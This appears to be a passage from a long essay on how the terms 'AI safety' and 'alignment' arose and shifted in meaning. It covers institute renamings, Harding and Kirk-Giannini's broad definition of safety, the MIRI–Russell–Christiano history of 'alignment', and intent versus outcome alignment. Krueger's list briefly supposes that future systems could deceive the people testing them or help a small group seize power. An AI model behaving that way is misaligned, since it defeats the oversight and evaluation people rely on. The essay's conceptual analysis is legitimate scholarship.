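There is less evidence about researchers, companies and funders. Krueger reports that some "AI safety" work was renamed "AI security", but he gives no figures. Bengio and his colleagues kept the title *International AI Safety Report* in 2026, a year after the British government renamed its institute. Several of the 2025 academic papers on the term's meaning also have "AI safety" in their titles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "secure deployment" in a joint press release welcoming the British change, but people commonly borrow their host's vocabulary in such releases. The National Science Foundation had to change its wording.

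These examples suggest that "AI security" became an additional label, used mainly when dealing with governments, and that "AI safety" remained in ordinary use through late 2026. They are too few to rule out a larger shift in part of the field. Comparing job advertisements, calls for grant applications and paper titles from before and after February 2025 could help show whether one occurred.

### Whether to give the word up

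The case for dropping "safety" is that the word had become a political liability. If officials associate "AI safety" with censorship or "woke AI", a researcher who wants them to fund tests for biological weapons does better to call the same tests security work. Events in Congress give this some support. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican. He might have sponsored the same bill for an "AI Safety Institute", but the new name is unlikely to have made the bill harder to advance.

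Defenders of the word "safety" can reply that dropping it concedes the critics' point. Kyle explained the new name by saying that the institute's work didn't centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which implied that the old name had suggested otherwise. That made anyone who kept saying "AI safety" a little easier to dismiss. Opponents can also make the same accusation against the replacement. Lutnick complained of censorship "under the guise of national security" on the same day that his department replaced "safety" with "security".

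What happened to the two institutes later doesn't show whether dropping the word "safety" helped them. The American one dropped it and still lost its leaders and stopped publishing some of its findings. The British one has a much larger budget, but its government was never hostile to its work. The reply seems stronger when the audience is the public, because people already know what safety means from other products. When the Associated Press explained CAISSI's job in November 2026, it compared the center to the agency that crash-tests cars.

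## A philosophical proposal to redefine "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?* (*Philosophical Studies*, June 2025), Jacqueline Harding of Stanford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark try to change what "AI safety" means. Unlike most others who have tried this, they say openly that they are doing conceptual engineering. Both have some connection to the researchers whose usage they want to change. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2023), which links safety closely to extinction risk, mentioned work by each of them in news of its philosophy fellowship.

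### The Safety Conception and its rivals

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to the field of AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The kind of harm makes no difference, so research on biased hiring software and research on machines that might seize power both qualify.

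The definition still leaves a good deal out. Whether a company is entitled to the power its AI gives it is a question of legitimacy, not harm. A bank may owe a rejected loan applicant an explanation of its algorithm's decision even if explaining prevents no further harm. The definition also largely excludes work on justice for people whom AI has already hurt and work on using AI to improve political representation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention such cases to show that their definition isn't trivial. But these exclusions also make it less welcoming to AI ethics researchers than it first appears, since much of their work is about power and justice.

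Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower views. The Catastrophic Conception is that AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and that a project counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. This definition would exclude Nick Bostrom's theoretical arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

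### What researchers say and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but that the field doesn't operate that way. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe guides their use of a word, and its operative concept, which actually guides it.

In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) illustrates the difference with an example from her son's school. Under the district's rule, any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy. One morning when they were running late, her son told her not to worry, because on Wednesdays his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. The manifest concept of tardiness was arriving after the bell, but the operative concept in that classroom was arriving after the teacher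 had handed in the attendance sheet.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote four definitions to show that the Safety Conception is the manifest concept in AI safety. Only one, from an online encyclopedia, really matches the Safety Conception. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, both refer to unintended behaviour, which doesn't obviously cover deliberate misuse. The US AI Safety Institute referred only to the risks of "advanced AI". Researchers may therefore be further from accepting the Safety Conception, even in words, than the paper suggests.

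The evidence about the operative concept is also mostly quotations. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who found its members generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". They also cite an introduction to "AGI safety" by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and read him as using that phrase for the whole field. But a writer who thought AI safety was a broader subject would have good reason to specify AGI, so his wording could equally count against their reading. A record of which projects safety funders paid for and which papers safety conferences accepted would be the equivalent of the attendance sheet.

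*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) comes closer to that. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and the links between the two depended on a handful of authors. This is good evidence that the groups seldom work together, though researchers in most specialties write mainly with one another. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of "safety", because Roytburg and Miller started from a description of safety research as centred on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk.

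### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Haslanger's method, which she calls ameliorative inquiry, is to ask what people need a concept for and then work out which concept would best serve that purpose. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) wanted concepts that would help in fighting injustice, so she defined women partly by their subordinate position in society. She later accepted that a just society would have no women in this sense. She wasn't trying to report the word's ordinary meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's title echoes hers, which asks what gender and race are and what we want them to be.

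Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical research programmes belong together and helps to reduce the harm that AI causes. They argue that a concept can help or harm people indirectly, because people's idea of a field influences which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

Their argument from explanation starts with two researchers who have little in common except that both want to prevent harm from AI. One asks whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and the other writes software that detects abnormal inputs. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the software work, and the Engineering Conception would exclude the theory. Everyday and catastrophic harms can also have the same cause. For example, the text a language model learned from can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions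 for making a bomb.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition would also reduce harm. They imagine three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and policymakers consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harms from future systems count, and in the "Engineering Scenario", only engineering methods do. They conclude that the first community is likely to prevent the most harm, because the other two will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more.

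### Is the conclusion built in?

The argument from explanation depends on which research programmes count as typical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples include robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and theories of power-seeking. Someone who started from MIRI's publications would find the Catastrophic Conception a much better fit. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's choice is reasonable as a description of published research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found few papers on extinction in their review. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press), they add that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical ways of reducing a risk.

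But a definition can explain what typical safety research has in common without being as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. If AI safety is the prevention of accidents, roughly as Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016, then the theorist and the programmer belong to one field because both worry about systems doing things nobody intended. This definition fits work on malicious users less well, which counts against it, but it easily excludes state surveillance and deliberate propaganda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't consider it as a rival because they treat the 2016 definition as a version of their own. They argue that any narrower definition risks hiding important connections, but any boundary around a field will hide some. They also doubt that anything broader could unify the field, yet "making AI go well" is a single aim that covers benefits as well as harms.

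The argument from harm reduction has a more serious problem. The Safe Scenario is described as one where people choose projects by how much harm those projects prevent, so of course they prevent a lot. A definition only settles which projects are eligible, and a funder could adopt the Safety Conception and still choose badly among them.

The comparison also covers only one field. Cancer researchers don't study heart disease, but other people do, so it isn't neglected. If safety researchers dealt only with catastrophes, AI ethics researchers would still work on bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the separation has drawbacks, because each group misses the other's ideas and a politician who asks for "AI safety" experts hears from only one of them. That may well be true, but they don't estimate how large those drawbacks are, and specialisation has benefits to weigh against them.

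Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that one concept of AI safety is best for researchers and policymakers alike. Haslanger was also less ambitious here, saying explicitly that her framework allowed different definitions for different concerns. Similarly, a funder dividing up a budget and a regulator deciding what to test might need different concepts of AI safety.

### Would extinction risk get less attention?

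People who want a narrow definition fear that a broad field would neglect extinction risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, and should not come first otherwise. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm. So if the field adopted both their definition and their judgement, catastrophic risk would probably get less attention, and the two sides disagree about whether that would be a mistake.

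The definition can't settle how much work should go to preventing extinction rather than other harms. Suppose a project lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, more than most research could be expected to save. Researchers who trust estimates of this kind could all accept the Safety Conception and keep working almost entirely on extinction, while those who distrust them would work more on fraud and discrimination.

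Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist, which gives their opponents some support. If all projects competed for the same grants, reviewers might favour results they could check, even where the expected harm was smaller. Someone worried about extinction could therefore reasonably want a protected budget for work on that risk. The size of this effect is uncertain, since neither study Häggström cites tested what happens when a field broadens its definition.

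The proposal may also have a political downside. Haslanger thinks that whether reformers may take over an existing word depends partly on the unintended effects of doing so. Krueger describes one such effect in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the conflation of "AI safety" with wokeness, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't weigh. They are more concerned about safetywashing, and argue that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But Fearnley and Habli see the same danger in a broad definition, so this concern doesn't clearly favour either definition.

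### A separate field under any name

Harding and Kirk-Giannini rule out Yudkowsky's suggestion of separate names for separate problems as a compromise. They say that their arguments apply to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline". Their objection would stand even if everyone who worked on extinction stopped using the phrase "AI safety".

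So their main target is how researchers organise themselves. Everyone could start calling bias research "AI safety" while the two groups went on publishing at different conferences, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have changed how the term is used but achieved little else. The groups could also start working together without redefining the term. Roytburg and Miller want to unite the same groups, but they use "safety" for the work of one group and "alignment" for the work of both. Evidence about what "AI safety" first meant therefore does little to refute the proposal.

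It also requires Harding and Kirk-Giannini to show that a specialised field would do damage under any name. Fearnley and Habli argue that keeping safety and ethics at least partly distinct can help people decide who is responsible for what, choose suitable methods and organise research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept specialties within one larger field, since the boundary they oppose is a "sharp" one. But they don't say how much separation would be too much.

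### Uptake by late 2026

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end by recommending that researchers present work on social and catastrophic harms at the same conferences, and create new ones if the existing ones can't accommodate both. They say people who study toxic language should follow research on the inner workings of models, and people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. They also say that companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider projects that don't claim to reduce catastrophic risk.

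These recommendations are sensible if the aim is to change an operative concept, because they concern what people do. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't explain how to get companies and funders to adopt them. They take a description of conceptual engineering from Cappelen's *Fixing Language* without discussing his argument that nobody controls meaning. They expect many readers to find the recommendations obvious, and consider that a virtue. Being obvious may not help much, since by their own account researchers can agree with a broad definition and carry on as before.

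The clearest use of the definition so far is by one of its proposers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of approaches to safety by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), describes the field as "focused on mitigating the harms caused by AI systems". This is still the second stage in Matsui's scheme, in which someone uses a word in a new way but others have not yet imitated it.

Other writers have continued to offer their own definitions. Fearnley and Habli cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini on why the boundaries of a field matter, but decline to defend any definition. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes a separate one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to settings without an attacker and leaves attacks to security, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini count resistance to attacks among the field's central topics. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller still used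 "safety" in the narrow sense.

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) ask what counts as harm, which the Safety Conception leaves open. Two people can accept the Safety Conception and still disagree about whether an image generator that draws America's founding fathers as Black is safe, because they disagree about whether it has harmed anyone.

Meanwhile, institutions were moving in the opposite direction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the US AI Safety Institute in support of their definition, but the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name three weeks before the journal published their paper. The second *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy the following year. Neither change was a response to the paper, and no company or funder appears to have reorganised its work because of it. However, eighteen months is short by Koch's standards, and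 academic arguments often spread slowly.

Some of the researchers the definition would bring into AI safety may not want to join. In 2023, Chen, who works at the research institute Data & Society, was uneasy even about Vice President Harris's broad definition, because her speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

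## How "alignment" was chosen, narrowed and widened again

"Alignment" has a better-documented history than "AI safety". The people who introduced it knew they were choosing a name, and several of them later argued in public about what they had meant by it. Their memories conflict in places, but some can be checked against dated documents.

### Replacing "Friendly AI"

MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI". In 2001 Yudkowsky's group defined this as the study of how to get actions that benefit humans, and don't harm them, from AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition concerned behaviour, so a system that behaved well only because its designers had restricted its abilities would have satisfied it, whatever its goals.

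But a friendly person is someone who means well, so "Friendly AI" sounded like a project to give machines good values. One participant in MIRI's decision recalls that the institute wanted "a more generic and low-content word" for the whole technical problem. A reader quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* similarly remembers that "friendly" and "unfriendly" confused people because their special meanings were far from the plain ones. By 2014 the subject was also starting to become an established field, so the name mattered more.

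One alternative term, "the control problem", came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *AI alignment*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) objected that such terms can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and its builders had to wrestle with it. He also objected to "AI safety", arguing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, and that getting good outcomes should likewise be part of building an advanced AI. He wanted "alignment" to convey the idea of pointing an AI in a direction.

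### Who proposed the word

Most accounts credit the term "AI alignment" to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, the contributor davidad traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014. MIRI was drafting a research agenda that autumn, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI later found that the drafts used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November.

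People disagree about how MIRI and Russell both came to use the term. According to an account written after a conversation with Yudkowsky, Russell proposed "the alignment problem" to MIRI, which liked it, and both began using it in public. According to another account from MIRI's side, the institute and Russell coordinated to introduce the term. But when asked at an event, Russell said he had not coined the name. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, looked over the first account and said it didn't quite match his recollections.

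The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Russell could have suggested a phrase he hadn't invented. Davidad found "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which had only 18 citations and may or may not have influenced Russell. Language Log points to a nearly parallel use in "Aligning actions", published in 1976 by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. MIRI's writers had also used the ordinary word before adopting it as a name. Bensinger found that earlier texts described systems as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

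The accounts from MIRI's side agree that Russell took the alignment problem to be giving an AI good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI still meant getting good behaviour by any technical means. Those means included limiting a system's abilities and "boxing" it, or confining it so that it can't affect the outside world. The two sides noticed the difference only gradually, after both had started using the word. So even if researchers could establish who said "alignment" first, they would not have an agreed original meaning.

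Russell himself did not stick with the word. According to davidad, he later called the problem "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and by his 2019 book "the problem of control", which is close to the name he and MIRI had both disliked in 2014. Davidad concludes that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" derives at least partly from MIRI's.

### The definition on Arbital

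Yudkowsky defined AI alignment as the "overarching research topic" of how to build very capable AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea that people were still debating. He meant the term to cover the whole field, including arguments about how quickly an AI might gain abilities once it passed certain thresholds. He reserved Russell's phrase, "the value alignment problem", for what he called the primary subproblem of matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

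The entry is dated 26 March 2015, but Yudkowsky last updated it in January 2017. Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, has a screenshot showing that the entry contained the broad definition by that edit. He could not easily find the 2015 wording, but the definition is probably older than January 2017.

In its formal papers, MIRI defined the word as a property of a system, while the definition on Arbital describes a field of research, so the institute could use both without noticing any conflict. In its research agenda of December 2014, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a second agenda, in July 2016, it used "aligned" as shorthand for being aligned with the interests of the operators. The definitions in the two agendas differ on whether the system has to benefit everyone or only the people running it.

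MIRI's practical aims had changed as well. Yudkowsky's early proposal was "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew and understood more, and combine their wishes fairly. As AI advanced, MIRI came to think this was too ambitious for a first powerful system, and that developers should begin with a few limited tasks that would keep other AIs from destroying the world. To illustrate the difficulty, its researchers asked how to get an AI to produce two strawberries identical at the cellular level without causing anything strange or disruptive. In this work "aligned" meant something like "possible to aim". But MIRI didn't want to give up its larger ambition, so it used the word for both.

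### Christiano's narrow definition

Paul Christiano had called his subject "AI control" and blogged under that name. In 2017, after an email discussion with several people at MIRI, he switched to "AI alignment" at Bensinger's suggestion. Bensinger had proposed the term for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, which arises between developers and the AI they build. Christiano later said that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger meant.

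Christiano published his definition in April 2018. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He said this was much narrower than some other definitions. It covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing her best for her employer. She is still aligned if she misunderstands an instruction, overlooks a side effect, doesn't know that her employer would mind it, or even builds an unaligned AI by mistake. More knowledge would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

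In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Christiano calls A aligned. In philosophical terms, he intends the definition *de dicto*: A is trying to do "what H wants", under that description, but is mistaken about what that is. On the other reading, *de re*, A would have to be trying to do the thing H in fact wants, which is to buy oranges. Christiano thought that reading was defensible too, but liked it less because it brings in many problems that he considered less urgent and expected to need quite different techniques.

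The definition therefore excludes the problem of finding out what is right, as well as most of what makes a system competent. It also excludes boxing, since a boxed system might still be trying to do something its operator doesn't want. A system that is trying to help must still decide when to ask its operator a question, but deciding badly doesn't make it misaligned.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knew how to apply words like "trying" to an AI. He thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its developers trained it for, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and that doesn't make reproductive success what people are trying to achieve. He hoped later research would reveal a more exact concept behind the rough one. He had no strong view on whether the problem should be called "alignment", as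 long as it had a name.

### Did the broad sense come first?

When the post appeared on LessWrong later that year, Dai objected that MIRI and others had already been using "AI alignment" in a broader sense. He worried that someone who knew the Arbital definition might read that a colleague was optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment and conclude that the colleague was optimistic about the entire problem of getting good outcomes from AI. Dai also felt that using the narrow sense implied agreement with Christiano about which problems mattered most, though that is a separate dispute.

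Dai thought the earlier sense should have priority. He cited the Arbital page and the history of "Friendly AI", which had included the problem of understanding people's values. In a later discussion he also quoted one of Christiano's own documents, linked from a 2017 post, which defined AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

Christiano replied that MIRI's first definition, from 2014, was about a system's goals and so was close to his. He noted that in a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky introduced alignment with a robot whose goals differ from ours and repeatedly used the image of pointing an AI in the right direction. Nearly every topic listed on Arbital under "AI alignment" also fitted the narrow sense. Christiano at first believed that the Arbital definition came after his own change of terminology, but later conceded that he had misread the date.

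Dai and Christiano were each partly right. Dai showed that a broad definition was in print before the narrow one. Christiano showed that the research called alignment was mostly about the motives of AI systems. In Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept was broad and the operative concept was fairly narrow. It is therefore quite doubtful that there was ever a settled broad meaning for Christiano to displace, and he later described the early usage as a mess of imprecise definitions.

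Part of the argument was about the word "want" rather than "alignment". Dai asked about a person who is mistaken about her own values and so wants something harmful. A system that tried to give her what she wanted seemed to be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by MIRI's. Christiano answered that by "want" he meant some hard-to-define idealisation, closer to what she would want on reflection. Dai said he might once have understood this and then forgotten it. Dai was an unusually careful reader and had the definition in front of him, so this counts a little against Pinder's expectation that explicit definitions work for those who read them.

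Dai and Christiano also tried to agree on names. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, had suggested dividing the overall problem into motivation (getting a system to try to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). Dai proposed keeping "alignment" for the broad problem and calling the narrow one "AI motivation". Christiano refused because most existing uses of "alignment" would have to change, and because "motivation" would make people think of AI systems as even more human. He proposed calling the broad problem "beneficial AI". Dai thought this was the best choice based on the words alone, and said he would be fine with it "if everyone could coordinate" on the change. Both could accept these terms, but neither could make anyone else use them, and Christiano suspected that MIRI would not like "beneficial AI".

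Christiano grew more critical of the broad definition over the years, eventually calling it "absolutely terrible" because practically any work might count. People who study AI ethics think they are making the outcomes of AI better, and so do many engineers who make systems more capable. He argued that anyone who defined the word so widely had no right to complain when other people used it for their own work. This is a strong objection to using the definition to mark off a field, but its defenders had chosen it to keep researchers focused on the result. They feared that a narrower definition would lead people to neglect a useful technique because it didn't count as alignment.

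### Intent alignment and outcome alignment

According to Dai, Christiano began to say "intent alignment" after their discussion. In his talk *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano treated alignment in this sense as one part of "making AI go well", alongside competence and coping with the effects of AI on the world, and placed his own research under alignment. Like Block's qualified terms for "consciousness", "intent alignment" gave the narrow problem its own name.

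Other people adopted "outcome alignment" for the broader idea. A system is intent-aligned if its intentions match what is good, and outcome-aligned if its effects do. The person who explained this contrast in one forum discussion thought "intent alignment" was the cleaner category and "outcome alignment" was closer to what people ultimately care about. But even these terms needed explaining. Another participant distinguished four possibilities, which the two of them then tried to match to the names:

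| | The system intends to | The system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the person wants it to do | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment |
| Serving the person's true goals | No separate name | No separate name |

The questioner had assumed that "outcome alignment" meant succeeding in serving the person's true goals, and thought it important to have a name for intending to serve them. The respondent said the second row was only a variation on the first, in which the person wants the AI to work out her true goals. That answer will be less satisfying to someone who believes that people are often wrong about their own values.

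The qualifiers caught on among people who already knew about the ambiguity, but they did not replace the plain word. About six years after adopting "AI alignment", Christiano was still using it in his narrow sense, and said he had tried to be consistent. One contributor to the Alignment Forum, a research site founded in 2018, proposed that everyone reserve "alignment" for intent alignment. Dai wanted people to return to the broad sense, and noted that the forum had the word in its name. Bensinger, quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, considers "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, but an imperfect one because it conflicts with Russell's and Christiano's terms.

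Another participant, who had been close to MIRI's original choice, wrote that he had "basically given up" on achieving a uniform meaning. He thought the best anyone could do was to specify intent or outcome alignment where the difference mattered. He still rejected the claim that "alignment" naturally refers to intentions. He said that countries can be aligned for a time because of their circumstances, without caring about each other, and that engineers align parts that have no goals. The person he was arguing with found it odd to call a system aligned if it wanted to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it. Both uses of the word are ordinary English, which helps explain why neither person could win by appealing to ordinary usage.

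### Training language models to follow instructions

The word spread while these people argued. Davidad lists Shah's newsletter in April 2018, the Alignment Forum that July, a change of wording on Wikipedia in April 2020 and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* that October. OpenAI appointed an "alignment team lead", and DeepMind published papers about alignment. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, introduced Christiano as someone who had run OpenAI's "language model alignment team".

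Language models did more than any definition to change what "alignment" meant. Krueger (2026) explains how in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only to predict the next word of text from the internet. It didn't follow instructions, but it could do many tasks if a user gave it the right opening text. Given a short list of English fruits with their French names, ending in "apple", it would probably continue with "pomme". The model already had the ability, but developers had to train it to act as if it "wanted" to use that ability when someone asked. They did this with alignment techniques, which turned the model into a product that anyone could use.

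Before then, most AI researchers weren't thinking about alignment, and many doubted it was a real problem or thought it silly to talk about a machine's intentions. Krueger says the subject went from nonsense to a central part of AI "almost overnight". Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want. This is broader than getting them to want to do what we want, because a model can also fail a task for lack of skill. It is also narrower in one way than anything MIRI or Christiano had in mind, because someone can work on it without considering more powerful systems.

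Nobody proposed this change or argued for it. In Landes's terms, it began with the world, because a new kind of system gave thousands of people a use for the word. The discovery of Eris had put similar pressure on "planet", but astronomers responded by voting on a definition, whereas AI researchers just started using "alignment" differently.

Some of the earlier users were unhappy. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion complained that industry researchers used "alignment" for training a model to be more knowledgeable. Another argued that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better was capability work and had nothing to do with alignment. Christiano said that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but if it already understands them, training it to follow them is alignment. By his definition, a good part of the companies' work was alignment.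 He also denied that "alignment" had ever simply meant keeping AI from killing everyone, since Russell's sense, MIRI's, Bostrom's control problem and his own were all broader. He found it "lame" to be angry with the companies over the word.

As the narrow sense spread, it raised the question of whose wants count. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Bostrom described alignment as making sure AI systems are "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". The article replies that those people are, for now, private companies. Christiano's definition refers to an operator, who might be the company or its customer, and one can want something the other forbids. The MIRI account written after talking to Yudkowsky expresses a related fear that idealistic young researchers would take "alignment" to mean a field devoted to making AI useful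 to powerful people.

By this stage people were using "alignment" for very different problems. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six, each of which somebody calls "the Alignment Problem". They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, protecting human agency, and ensuring good long-term results for society. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, someone who preferred "alignment" to "safety" for his own work said that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word.

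### Krueger's list of confusions

Krueger describes five mistakes that he thinks the word now encourages. One is confusing alignment with assurance, which is the ability to tell whether a system is aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing goals into it, so it is hard to know which goals it has learned. Krueger thinks that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that its own staff think the model is aligned. He doesn't quote any company's definition, so this is best read as an experienced researcher's judgement of how developers talk.

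People also speak as if a system either is or isn't aligned, although every existing system sometimes misbehaves. They need to know how much alignment is enough, but nobody does. They also confuse intent alignment with value alignment, in which a system acts on a person's values without waiting for instructions. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that acts on its own has to understand its user's values far better, especially if she can't take back the power she has given it.

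Another mistake is to assume that methods that work on present systems will work on much more intelligent ones, which might deceive the people testing them or work quite differently because other AIs had designed them. A final mistake is to assume that solving the technical problem would be enough to prevent catastrophe. AI could be aligned with companies that care about little besides profit, or could help a small group seize power.

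Krueger says all five mistakes make the situation look better than it is. That is plausible for a phrase like "our model is aligned", which is mostly what he discusses. But the word can also make a situation look worse. A reader who knows "misalignment" from discussions of human extinction may be overly alarmed to read that a chatbot has a "misalignment" problem when it only flatters its users.

Two of the mistakes could happen under any definition. Even if everyone said "intent alignment", they could still overrate their tests or expect current methods to work on superintelligent systems. Better terms would help most with the confusion between intentions and values and the assumption that technical success is enough.

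### Aimability and goalcraft

Mijic (2023), in *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, proposes replacing "alignment" with two new terms. "Aimability" is the ability to make an AI system do what its creator or user intends, whether good or bad. "Goalcraft" is the study of which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. Mijic compares the existing term to a field called "Gud Car Studies" that groups people who design engines with people who work out where to drive.

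He argues that the lack of a word for goalcraft has practical consequences. Almost all technical work on alignment is work on aimability, where researchers can improve a measurable result and publish a paper. He fears that if the other half of the subject has no name, few people will study it, and extremists may end up choosing the goals of superintelligent systems. The missing word is unlikely to be the main cause of this neglect. Yudkowsky says that years earlier he had discouraged discussion of life after superintelligence, because people would waste time arguing about politics while a more urgent technical problem remained unsolved. The leading proposal about goals also had a name, CEV, but one reader said that discussion of it had still petered out around 2010.

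Mijic ran some informal polls on Twitter and reports that people were "relatively evenly split" between the two meanings of "alignment", but he gives no figures and doesn't say who answered. People who follow a writer on AI risk are more likely than most to have met both senses. The polls are reasonable evidence that neither sense had replaced the other among people interested in the subject, but not evidence about the general public.

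Readers' responses show some difficulties with coining terms. One reader thought that neither word would catch on with serious people and that "goalcraft" sounded like something from fantasy fiction. Another said that researchers already used "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" for the same distinction. A third questioned whether the two problems could be separated so neatly, because an AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world to pursue good goals but is easier to aim when its knowledge is restricted. Krueger drew a very similar distinction in 2026 but used the terms "intent alignment" and "value alignment" instead of Mijic's.

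## Whether a narrower "alignment" is still the same subject

Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Researchers who adopt this definition may be studying the old subject more carefully, or they may have moved to a different subject and kept the name. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since 1963, when P. F. Strawson criticised Carnap's method of explication.

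### Carnap's four criteria

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap used heat to illustrate how scientists replace everyday concepts. People start by calling things warm or cold. Then they compare them and say that one thing is warmer than another. Finally, physicists introduce temperature, which assigns each thing a number. Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

1. Similarity: the new concept is close enough to the old one to take its place for the purpose at hand. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, although a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.
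2. Exactness: the new concept has clear rules of use. Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can read the same thermometer.
3. Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people state general truths. Physicists have laws relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, but no such laws about how warm it feels.
4. Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

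According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the replacement relevant, while the other criteria make it an improvement. Simplicity matters least and is used to choose between candidates that do well on the rest. The criteria can conflict. Temperature would be more similar to warmth if it depended on how things feel to the skin, but then it would be useless for stating laws about gases.

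### Strawson's objection

Strawson thought that explication could not solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Everything in the book may be true, but the man wanted to know about something else. A philosopher who answers an everyday puzzle with an exact scientific concept has only managed "to change the subject".

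Burgess and colleagues raise the same worry about free will. Philosophers have long debated whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. If philosophers adopted an improved concept of free will, the question might become easier to answer, but it might no longer be the question they started with. According to McPherson and Plunkett (2024), the thought behind such objections is that a shift in topic is an objectionable "break".

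The objection doesn't show that physicists were wrong to introduce temperature, since they wanted to answer new questions. It applies when someone offers the new concept as a way of answering the old question.

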